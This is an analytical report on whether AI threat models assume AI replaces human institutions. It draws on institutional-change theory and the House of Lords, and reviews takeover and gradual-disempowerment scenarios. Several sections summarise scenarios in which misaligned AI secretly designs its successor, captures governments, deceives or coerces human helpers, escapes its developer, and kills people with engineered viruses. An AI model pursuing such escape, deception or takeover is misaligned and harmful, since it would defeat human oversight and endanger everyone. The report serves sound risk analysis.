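# Do AI threat models assume that AI replaces human institutions?

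## What is the difference between replacing an institution and being added to it?

An AI threat model describes, step by step, how AI could lead from present conditions to catastrophe. The term comes from computer security, where a threat model describes who might attack a system and how. Researchers have produced many for AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several that end with people losing control. They include Cotra's claim that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI probably leads to that outcome unless developers take specific countermeasures, and Dung's four-premise argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

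The most familiar threat model is takeover, in which AI systems, or a few people using them, seize control against everyone else's will. Gradual disempowerment requires no seizure. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines outcompete them at the work. Failure of oversight is narrower. People keep checking what AI systems do, but the checks stop working. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how human evaluators have so far been able to spot bad behaviour in a model and penalise it, but can't do so once a model misbehaves in ways they no longer notice or understand.

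Institutions, meaning the lasting sets of rules and roles through which people act together, often survive the arrival of something new by absorbing it. AI threat models often seem to describe a world in which AI already does the work of firms, armies and ministries, and the people are gone or idle. This may seem odd to a reader who comes from history or political science. This report tests the suspicion that threat models treat AI as a full substitute for human institutions without saying so, and that their conclusions depend on this assumption. If that is right, a world in which people and AI run the same institutions together for decades calls for different threat models, or at least different numbers.

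Some threat models state openly that AI replaces human workers, though the claim can be disputed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents risks as chains of events, and its chain for gradual loss of control includes the step "AI displaces human labour". The closest thing in print to the suspicion that threat models assume replacement without saying so is *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios. It objects that in one of them AI systems run society while nobody challenges them, and it judges the forecasts of the whole class rather unlikely. This objection is about missing resistance rather than missing people, since people could resist and lose, or still be necessary without ever resisting.

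### Four ways an institution can change

Political scientists have terms for this difference. Following Streeck and Thelen (2005), *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) sorts institutional change into four forms according to what happens to the rules.

Displacement removes the existing rules and brings in new ones. Revolutions do this abruptly, but it can also happen slowly. In China and Cuba, market institutions grew up in competition with state-controlled ones and drew people away from them. Layering puts new rules on top of the old ones or beside them, and the old ones stay in force. A government that adds a voucher scheme to an existing school system is layering, even if the vouchers later weaken neighbourhood schools and their local funding. In drift, the rules stay the same but produce different results because their surroundings change. Japan's Liberal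 Democratic Party held on to power partly by not moving seats in the Diet to the cities as voters moved there. Conversion also leaves the rules formally unchanged, but people use them for a new purpose, as when new leaders turned the YMCA from a mainly religious mission into a broader community organisation.

Mahoney and Thelen also say that which form to expect depends on whether defenders of the old arrangement can block change and how much discretion the rules leave to those who apply them. The last column of the table describes an invented public office that pays unemployment benefits and begins to use AI.

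| Form | Old rules | New rules | Where to expect it | AI in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Go | Yes | Weak power to block, little discretion | A new statute closes the office and an automated system pays claimants |
| Layering | Stay | Yes | Strong power to block, little discretion | A new procedure has software draft each decision; officials still decide |
| Drift | Stay, but nobody updates them | No | Strong power to block, much discretion | AI-written claims multiply tenfold; staff numbers and deadlines stay as they were |
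| Conversion | Stay, with a new use | No | Weak power to block, much discretion | Managers count a single click as the "review by an official" that the law demands |

The speed of a change does not show whether an institution is being replaced or added to. Replacement can take decades, and small additions can add up to a transformation, so a slow transition to AI would not by itself show that people were keeping their roles.

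A second caution is that the four forms describe rules, while talk of AI replacing institutions is mostly about who does the work. Suppose an AI system did everything a judge does, under the same law and in the same court. The judge would be gone but the rules would remain, so this would not be displacement in Mahoney and Thelen's sense but something closer to conversion. For AI threat models, replacement therefore has to mean that AI does an institution's work and makes its decisions, so that the institution could run without people. The alternative is layered coexistence, in which people still staff and partly direct the institution and AI works alongside them.

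The theory gives some reason to expect layering where law and politics protect the incumbents. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions, but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones alongside. Judges, doctors and civil servants may well be similarly able to preserve the existing rules but not to keep AI out. The argument is weaker for private firms, where an owner can often close a department without needing a vote.

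### The House of Lords

Mahoney and Thelen open with the upper chamber of the British parliament, which grew out of informal consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century. By the early nineteenth century, its members inherited their seats. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish the chamber but passed up several chances to do so during the twentieth century.

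Instead, Parliament altered the Lords repeatedly over a century. The Lords blocked the budget of 1909, and the Parliament Act of 1911 took away their power to veto most bills, as the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* recounts. They could still delay those bills for up to two years, according to UK Parliament's summary, until a second Act cut the limit to one year in 1949. In 1958 a Conservative government added life peers, appointed members whose seats do not pass to their heirs. In 1999 a Labour government removed 667 hereditary members and left 92. The last of them lost the right to sit when the parliamentary session ended on 29 April 2026, according to Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026).

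The life peers introduced to the House of Lords in 1958 are a clear example of layering. By 1999 they had almost entirely replaced the hereditary peers they had joined, and by 2026 the replacement was complete, though the House itself continued throughout. Layering can be a stage on the way to replacement, and the first few decades may not show whether it is.

The House of Lords also shows that formal power, the right to decide on paper, can change separately from effective power, the ability to change what happens. *A Stronger Second Chamber?* (Russell, 2010) distinguishes the two using the 1999 reform, which changed who sat in the chamber but not its formal powers. Many commentators expected the reform to weaken the house, because a Labour government with a huge majority was removing peers, and most of those who belonged to a party were Conservatives.

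Russell found the opposite. When the Commons rejects an amendment, the Lords can back down or insist. They insisted on 17 bills in 2001–5, compared with just 4 in the whole 1974–9 parliament, when Labour was also in government. The Lords also defeated the government 63 times a year in 2001–5, compared with 11 to 15 times a year under the Conservatives between 1979 and 1997, but this proves little because they had always been harder on Labour, which they defeated 75 times a year in 1974–9. Of 274 separate defeats between 1999 and 2006, the Lords got all or most of what they wanted in 40% and nothing in 42%. Russell calls the conclusions tentative, and some of the increase in resistance had begun before the reform. The proposed explanation is that no party now had a majority in the chamber, and that members felt more entitled to use powers they had always had.

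The House of Lords held up two bills in 2026. On 27 April it voted 316 to 165 to insist on its amendments to a government schools bill, according to the division list in UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026). That spring, a bill to allow assisted dying, which the Commons had backed twice, ran out of time in the Lords. *UK lawmakers to vote again on whether to allow assisted dying* (ABC News, 2026) reported that a near-identical bill returned to the Commons on 11 September, and that supporters hoped to use the Parliament Acts if the Lords stalled it again. MPs rejected the bill that day, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Vote Down Assisted Dying Bill* (2026). The Lords could only delay assisted dying, not block it permanently, but the delay was enough to stop it from becoming law.

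How often a power is used is a poor guide to its strength. The Commons has passed only seven bills without the Lords' consent under the main provision of the Parliament Acts, but the Institute for Government points out that much of the provision's effect comes from the threat of using it, since peers see little point in defeating a bill that the Commons can pass without them the next year.

Formal power can also differ from actual power when people work with AI. An official who must approve every recommendation an AI system makes, but lacks the time and knowledge to refuse one, has formal power but little actual power. A system with no legal standing may decide most cases if everyone adopts its drafts, even though the organisation chart would still list the same people.

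### The removal test

Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, focuses on output rather than rules. Cotra asks how much output a sector would lose if all the people in it stopped working. In every major sector so far, the answer has been 100%. Modern farms have tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters, but if no human could do any farm work, the farms would produce no food and everyone would starve.

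Cotra marks three thresholds on the way from there to full automation:

- **Adequacy** is the first point at which output without people is above zero. Machines limp along by themselves, at perhaps a tiny fraction of the normal rate.
- **Parity** is the first point at which losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the first point at which output rises when people leave. Chess is already there: a person paired with a chess engine can avoid losing to another engine by deferring to their own on every move, and so contributes nothing.

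In this test, the losses from removing people and from removing machines can add up to more than 100%, because each side needs the other. Taking away farm machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90%, and taking away the farmers would cut them by 100%. Cotra therefore warns against inferring that if people account for 70% of output, machines must account for the other 30%.

Suppose a parcel-sorting industry handles 100 parcels a minute using people and machines together, and people sorting by hand could handle 10. For simplicity, only the number of parcels that machines could sort alone changes from row to row.

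| Stage | People alone | Machines alone | Both | Loss if people go | Loss if machines go | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 90% | 190% |
| Past adequacy | 10 | 5 | 100 | 95% | 90% | 185% |
| Past parity | 10 | 20 | 100 | 80% | 90% | 170% |
| Well past parity | 10 | 80 | 100 | 20% | 90% | 110% |
| Supremacy | 10 | 105 | 100 | −5% (a gain) | 90% | 85% |

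If people alone produce P, machines alone produce M and both together produce B, then removing people reduces output by (B − M)/B and removing machines reduces it by (B − P)/B. These losses add up to 2 − (P + M)/B, which is exactly 100% only if P + M = B, meaning that neither side helps or hinders the other. If they need each other, the sum is higher. In the last row it is lower because people have begun to hinder the machines.

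Parity requires only that M be greater than P, meaning that machines alone can do more than people alone. In the third row, the industry has passed parity but would still lose four-fifths of its output if the people walked out, so parity doesn't mean that the workforce is nearly redundant. Cotra's milestone for "full automation of AI R&D" is harder to reach. It requires that the leading AI company's progress would slow by less than 25% if it dismissed its whole technical staff, a condition that the fourth row would meet.

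Nobody is going to run the removal test on a real industry. Cotra concedes that AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing, since no company would hand its research to AI systems that can only just do it. A figure from the test would also mean little unless it stated how long after the removal it was measured. A hospital that lost all its doctors this morning would look very different tonight than in a year, after the remaining staff had reorganised the work.

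### Tasks, authority and dependence

Saying that AI has "replaced" an institution conflates three changes that can happen at different times. AI may take over the institution's tasks. It may take over the authority to decide, which has a formal and an effective side, as the Lords found. It may also stop depending on people, so that AI systems could keep running even if nobody mined the quartz, made the chips or repaired the power lines.

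The removal test measures the first of these, one sector at a time. When applied to the industries that build and power AI, it measures the third. It does not measure authority. Shareholders can dismiss a company's board, even though the company would produce just as much if they all did nothing. Striking coal miners can cut off a country's electricity but have no seat in its cabinet.

An institution's tasks and its authority could pass to AI in either order. A central bank could leave all of its analysis to AI while a human committee still made the real decisions about interest rates. Authority could also pass to AI first. In a January 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. In the same post, Cotra imagines AI that could run its whole supply chain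 without people but still depends on them to build and maintain the power plants because nobody has handed that job over.

A takeover is by definition a change of authority. Whether AI systems must already be doing the institutions' tasks, and people must already rely on them to do so, depends on what the systems do after the takeover, especially whether they kill the people who keep the electricity running.

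## Do takeover scenarios need AI that can do without people?

Only some takeover scenarios need AI that can do without people. If AI systems killed everyone and then carried on, they would have to run their own power stations and make their own chips. If they ruled over people instead, those people could keep doing the work. The main scenarios also differ in when people lose control, and in some this happens while most of the world's physical work still depends on people.

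### Why killing everyone requires self-sufficiency

In the January 2026 post, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This takes much more than intelligence, because the systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on just to stay switched on. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into wafers and then chips, construct buildings for them and find new sources of power. Over longer periods, they would need substitutes for materials that ran short and some protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says today's AI can't do this.

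Cotra picked this milestone because of its link to extinction. If AI systems killed everyone before they could run without human help, they would not survive either.

A post for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses this to object to the most dramatic takeover stories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, wrote in 2022 that losing to a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. The post argues that this would be suicide for the AI, because the processors that run AI last about five to seven years. Their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few firms at each stage, and much of the know-how exists only in engineers' heads. An AI might hope to work everything out afterwards, but it would be staking its survival on skills it had never tried. If it tried them first, people would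 probably notice it making semiconductors, even though they may struggle to tell whether an AI is lying about its goals.

A critical commenter on the post accepts that an AI would need people at first but asks for how long. The commenter argues that an AI that worked hard on the problem would find partial solutions the post overlooks, such as stockpiling spare chips, which might keep it running for several years. The objection that AI needs people rules out only a sudden extinction that starts from something like today's economy.

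The objection also applies only to AI whose goals require it to keep running. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might kill everyone and stop running as a result. Terrorists who used AI to design a plague wouldn't need robots to replace people either.

### AI 2027: people lose control first

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. By June, most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. Removing all the human staff would still slow research by 50%, more than twice the loss that Cotra's milestone for full automation allows.

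That autumn, researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones its developers intended. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, which Kokotajlo's team thought more likely, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. In that ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. The table shows what happens next.

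| Date | Governments and armies | Firms | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Cabinet members, generals and leading members of Congress consult Agent-5 directly | OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy | Few firms hire new programmers; the robot factories don't exist yet |
| 2028 | Officials must still approve major decisions but almost always accept the AI's advice; generals agree to take people out of the loop | AI acts as central planner in special economic zones with little regulation | Many lose their jobs; some build robot factories for very high pay, with the AI directing them through phones and smart glasses |
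| 2029 | Leaders keep up a charade of leading | Managers keep up a charade of managing; a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy | Most people live on a lavish universal basic income |
| 2030 | Governments let the robot economy spread into areas where people live | Factories and solar panels cover the prairies | In the middle of the year, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the rest |

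In the scenario, people lose effective power at the end of 2027, lose most of their work over the next two years, and keep some formal power almost until they die. AI therefore replaces people after they lose control and before they go extinct. Only OpenBrain's own research operation loses most of its human work before people lose control. For much of 2028, the scenario describes layered coexistence with the AI in charge, since people are building the factories that will make them unnecessary.

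In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan (2026) asked Lifland why an AI that has already won would wait more than two years to kill everyone. Lifland replied that the AI loses little by waiting until it is extremely sure its base is self-sufficient. He also admitted that his team hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

Lifland also explained why the AI never tries to escape from OpenBrain. If it escaped, it would find few processors that it could use unnoticed, and people might unite against it, whereas by staying it can capture the company and then the government. This strategy depends on working human institutions, because an AI that steers a president gains little unless ministries and soldiers carry out the president's orders. It also means that the AI doesn't have to test a supply chain in secret. The AI builds its factories openly, and people pay for them because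 they want the growth and fear the other country's weapons.

Takeover scenarios don't require human extinction. Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, partly because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources.

The scenario depends on the robot economy growing extremely fast. By the end of 2028, the special zones are making a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the conversion of factures during the Second World War, and modern car plants, which produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car plant buys its steel, electronics and electricity from the rest of the economy, so this comparison is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could copy itself.

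Later revisions have mostly concerned dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work, which is Cotra's parity applied to one occupation. In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the 2025 scenario's pace. The scenario's prediction that China would have merged its AI projects into a national effort by then seemed to be wrong. The captured government and the robot economy come later in the scenario, so these checks can't test them yet. The group's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the group thinks governments should do, so it doesn't replace the 2025 scenario as a forecast.

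Lifland's median estimate of the time between automated coding and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task, is two years, with about a one in five chance of more than ten. Lifland told Filan that slower transitions are in some cases harder to analyse, and that they feel less pressing because people can deal with them later. That may help explain why the best-known scenarios have such short mixed periods.

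### Yudkowsky and Soares: the deaths come before the robots

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI that starts killing people while it still needs them. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the AI, called Sable, steals a copy of itself from the company that trained it and runs the copy on 2,000 processors. It makes money through scams and remote freelance work, and sabotages rival AI projects. Some military laboratories remain out of its reach, so it looks for a way to weaken human control without wrecking the infrastructure that keeps it running.

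Sable's solution is a virus that lets it choose whom to save. The infection resembles a mild cold, but about a month later it causes twelve types of cancer. Each patient needs a personalised cure, which takes a smaller version of Sable an hour to design. After six months, a tenth of the world's population is dead, and labour shortages have ended all resistance to automation. The cancers later return, and factories begin making humanoid robots to fill the jobs of the dead. For a time, the remaining people and the robots run the infrastructure together.

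Three years after its training, Sable works out how to make itself far more intelligent. It then builds self-replicating molecular machines that need neither people nor ordinary robots. Yudkowsky and Soares think Sable would probably kill the survivors deliberately, but people might also die because its fusion reactors heat the planet until the oceans boil.

Machines replace people in this story too, but because of mass death rather than because machines are cheaper. This would be very difficult, since robots would have to take over from the dead workers within a few years while power grids and chip factories kept running through a plague. The molecular machines would remove that difficulty, but nobody has built anything like them.

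Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on these details. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they chose a story that was plausible and easy to write, and they sketch some alternatives. In one, there is no sudden breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy, people patch its faults, and things go mostly fine until coordinated AI systems become able to cut humanity "out of the loop". So they don't think a slow transition would change the ending. But they only outline this version, and don't explain how the systems would gain that ability or keep themselves running afterwards.

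### Karnofsky: strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, argues that AI systems could overpower humanity without being much more intelligent than people, as long as there were many of them and they worked together.

The argument depends on training an AI system taking far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could run copies for a total of 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds. That is about 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for one year. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, so the copies would immediately add the equivalent of 6% to the workforce. They could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run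 more copies on each one.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that these AI systems would want to overthrow humanity and would coordinate to do it, and he asks only whether they could win. The systems he counts can do anything a remote worker can do, but they have no bodies. He expects people to partly make up for this by putting AI in charge of robots, vehicles and military drones. The systems could also recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises of better treatment later. Those allies could rent servers and buy land for an "AI headquarters" that would legally belong to people.

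Widespread automation would help AI systems take over, but Karnofsky doesn't think they strictly need it. If people kept AI to a small share of the world's computers, one escaped system would face little competition for the rest. The takeover plan also relies on human helpers at several points.

The argument is weaker on supplies, because a headquarters that bought its chips and electricity from outside would be vulnerable to a blockade. Karnofsky answers that the headquarters might look ambiguous for a long time and become dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they do with many small countries. That could deter a military attack, but it wouldn't force anyone to sell it chips.

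### Coups by people with loyal AI

A small group of people could also use AI to seize power. A general who orders soldiers to surround a parliament needs them to obey. To stay in power, the general also needs the obedience of police officers, tax collectors and senior officials. If AI systems loyal to the general did all these jobs, the general would not depend on people who could refuse.

The other ending of *AI 2027* comes close to this. The committee slows down, and OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that obeys senior company and government figures, who happen to use their power in ways that are mostly good for the world. But *AI 2027* warns in its summary that such a group could seize total power and then rely on fully loyal AI to keep it, without having to follow the law or listen to the public or even its former allies.

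This threat model assumes that AI replaces people, because the danger comes from removing those who might refuse to cooperate. But the replacement only has to happen in a few institutions. Armed forces, police and security services matter most, along with the senior officials who pass on orders and the AI company's own staff, who could alter or switch off the systems. Farms, hospitals and ports could keep all their workers, and a dictator would probably want them to. Even the army might not need to be fully automated, since loyal machines would only have to be strong enough to defeat or deter the human units that refused to join in.

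### When could AI do without people?

In 2026 the magazine *Asterisk* brought Cotra together with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI, for *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Their forecasts are decades apart. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and the January post adds that it might arrive within five. Lee's median forecast is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance that it arrives within twenty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never does.

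Much of their disagreement is about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that the robots' software limits them more than their hardware does. If so, better AI could quickly make them useful, and their numbers would already be growing by then.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are also a long way behind, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who led the discussion, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers may not have the sensors needed to collect training data about touch. She also gave the usual reply that robots could compensate with other sensors, much as driverless cars use lidar and radar alongside cameras.

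Lee is just as worried about repairs. A human body can work for decades, but a robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Six years earlier, Lee had gone to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that bring people lunch. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. They still haven't, perhaps because of maintenance costs and low profits. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, Lee would expect it to take ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair, which is far longer than *AI 2027* allows.

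Lee's other worry is tacit knowledge, the skills that people have but haven't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could learn an unfamiliar job by reading the textbooks and improving by trial and error. Collier points out that companies may have less reason to automate the many obscure jobs further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of those.

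AI might also do without humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Engineers are still far from being able to build a bird, even though they have built aeroplanes that outperform birds in some ways.

Both forecasts are personal judgements, not results from a formal model. The delivery robots are good evidence that a machine can work without being widely adopted, but delivering lunch earns little, while chipmakers can't keep up with demand. Cotra's forecast relies on software and physical automation advancing together, along with large gains in general intelligence, so a long delay in robotics alone could push back its date unless AI found another route. The forecasters largely agree on what to watch: the quality of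 robot hands, how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots cost and how often they need repairs.

### How many people would AI still need?

Cotra grants that AI could take control without being self-sufficient, and that it might manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure it needs. Lee partly agrees, saying that if people were willing to wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI told them, it could run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with this.

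Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra thinks a few thousand could plausibly be enough, working alongside millions of robots and doing the odd tasks the robots couldn't manage. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions because the remaining tasks are so scattered. For example, someone has to climb telephone poles to replace cables, crawl under buildings to connect them, and be on site at a mine in Chile if a resource comes from there.

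Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also need tens of millions of people to sustain them. In effect, Cotra thinks this number could fall several thousandfold before it reaches zero, while Lee thinks it could stay near its present level until quite late. They may partly be counting different things, since Cotra is asking what it takes to keep AI running and Lee is thinking of a modern civilisation with all its products. An AI that didn't care about most of those products could manage with fewer people, though Collier doubts that anyone could neatly separate the chip and energy industries from the rest of the economy.

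The number of people an AI needs affects how it could get them to cooperate. Cotra points out that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of defectors or captives might be enough. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would need food, wages and some kind of order, so an AI that depended on them would probably have to keep many existing institutions going. AI Impacts likewise argues that winning over everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder than winning over a small, carefully chosen group.

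AI could also get large-scale cooperation in more brutal ways. In a conversation with Filan, Lifland described a scenario in which AI releases a biological weapon and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. Millions of people would die, but the survivors could keep the power stations running.

### Which endings need replacement?

| Ending | What AI must replace | Where people could still work |
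|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and AI survives | The whole supply chain that builds, powers and repairs AI | Nowhere |
| Everyone dies and AI dies too | Nothing | Everywhere, until the attack |
| AI rules over living people | Possibly nothing; in *AI 2027*, most of the work of AI research | Most of the economy, including government offices and the army |
| A few people rule through loyal AI | Enough soldiers, police and officials to make refusal useless | Most of the economy |

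Takeover scenarios only partly take it for granted that AI will replace people. *AI 2027* and the story of Sable both describe how machines take over the work people do, and both acknowledge that AI can't safely kill everyone before then. Their assumption that this could happen within a few years is more doubtful.

If Lee is right about robots, an AI that wanted to survive would need to keep some people alive for decades. His reasons offer much less protection against a coup or an AI that rules through captured governments, because neither requires robots that can do physical work such as climbing telephone poles.

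## Does gradual disempowerment require that people be replaced?

Gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace people, and Kulveit and colleagues say it would replace them in decision-making, art and companionship as well as in their jobs. But some steps of the argument need far less replacement than others, and people could lose most of their influence while nearly all of them still had jobs.

### How people lose influence, step by step

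*Gradual Disempowerment* begins with why institutions serve people. People deliberately steer them by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions also have to look after people to some extent because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the steering, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Cheap machine substitutes for people would weaken both the steering and the dependence. AI systems wouldn't have to seek power for this to happen, since each firm or ministry would only be following its own incentives.

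In the economy, people are both the main workers and the main customers. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, consumer spending made up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour had stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. AI may be able to do the complex tasks too. Firms that had people closely check AI's decisions would lose business to firms that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs that AI seemed likely to take, giving employers even more reason to use AI. As wages fell, workers would have less to spend, and companies would give less weight to what they wanted.

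Wages would collapse only if AI replaced people in nearly all paid work. In a simplified model in the paper, inspired by simulations from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse some time before AI can do every task. Good wages while people and AI both do paid work therefore wouldn't show that people's position was safe.

Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, energy or land because AI systems outbid them.

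A culture's religions, recipes and political ideas survive only if people pass them on, so ideas that destroyed the communities holding them tended to disappear too. This put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI can already write stories and songs, and it could come to choose most of what people read and watch.

An early example of AI influencing culture is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models, some of which adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. People helped Sydney spread, and AI could influence culture in this way while people remained the entire audience. It would take much more for an ideology that killed its human followers to outlast them, because that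 could happen only if AI systems kept it going by themselves.

Drawing on Charles Tilly's work, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed citizens to pay taxes, do skilled work and fight willingly. Even a dictator needs police who obey. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government would have less to lose by ignoring the public. Elections could continue, with politicians relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

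Kulveit and colleagues don't say how far substitution must go at each step, and they list the tipping points as an open research question. The last column of this table is therefore an estimate based on the logic of each step.

| Step | What AI replaces | How complete the replacement must be |
|---|---|---|
| Wages collapse | Paid work | Nearly complete |
| People stay rich but stop steering the economy | Decisions about hiring, investing and buying | Most of the large decisions |
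| Culture drifts away from what is good for people | Writing, and choosing what people see | A large share; the audience can be entirely human |
| A culture outlives the people it kills | Human followers | Complete |
| The state can ignore taxpayers | Taxable human earnings | Enough to pay for what the government considers essential |
| The state can ignore refusals | Soldiers, police and officials | Enough to defeat or bypass those who refuse, as in a coup |
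| People can't afford necessities | Most human roles in the economy, and the state's reasons to help | Nearly complete |

Losses in one area speed up losses in the others. Rich companies can buy political and cultural influence, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and can do so long before they replace their staff. Attempts to fix one area can also weaken another. Suppose people lose their jobs to AI and the government supports them by taxing AI companies. They have an income again, but they now depend on the state, which no longer relies on them for tax revenue.

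### If people still supply 30% of what a state needs

Suppose AI supplies 70% of what a government needs and people supply the other 30%. The people's influence could be much greater than 30% or close to nothing, depending on what they supply. In each row below, all the people stop supplying their share at the same time.

| What people supply | What happens when they stop | Their influence |
|---|---|---|
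| 30% of tax revenue | The government loses 30% of its income, and could make this up by collecting 43% more from AI companies | Roughly 30%, or less |
| 30% of the work in ports and power stations, in jobs that machines can't do | Nearly everything stops | Far more than 30% |
| 30% of the army, when the machines could defeat them | The government still controls the country | Almost none |
| 30% of GDP, all of it from concerts, craft beer and fitness classes | GDP falls by 30%, but the food, electricity and police remain | Almost none |

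The tax example is the only one in which influence is even roughly proportional. In the others, influence depends on whether the government can manage without these particular people, and for how long. A government that could replace port workers with machines in a month might wait for a strike to fail.

In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Fernando Borretti writes that services make up about 80% of the French economy, but strikes in the remaining 20% can still paralyse the country. Borretti argues that office workers benefit from this, because their political weight rests partly on truck drivers and dockers who could shut everything down. Economic statistics count transport as a service, so these workers fall within the 80%. But this strengthens Borretti's main point, because a sector's size shows very little about how much damage its workers could do by striking.

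Borretti concludes that a group has power if it can coordinate and can also either fight or withhold vital work, so being indispensable isn't enough. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were poor, illiterate and scattered, so they had trouble acting together. Soviet workers were literate and did all the work, but the state watched and censored their communications, which made it hard for them to coordinate. AI could make that kind of surveillance much cheaper, so people might lose their leverage even while the state still needs their labour.

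The remaining leverage could also belong to very few people. If only power engineers and chip technicians could stop the machines, a government could pay them well and ignore everyone else. Office workers can rely on truck drivers' leverage only while both groups want roughly the same things.

Taxes have worked much like strikes, because a government that needs its citizens' money has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and urges governments to adopt one before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. But such a tax would also make governments more dependent on AI revenue, the danger Kulveit and colleagues see in redistribution.

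The paper on AI taxes also claims that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about those two countries, which are fairly rich. They are better examples of relative disempowerment, since their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. They only partly test the theory, because their rulers still need human soldiers, police and officials.

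In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička criticises AI threat models for leaving out human resistance, and this criticism applies to gradual disempowerment too. Jedlička adds that the feedback loops in gradual scenarios only make things worse. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI, and Jedlička expects highly skilled workers to organise better than the workers displaced by earlier machines. AI will also spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, so people may not lose influence everywhere at once.

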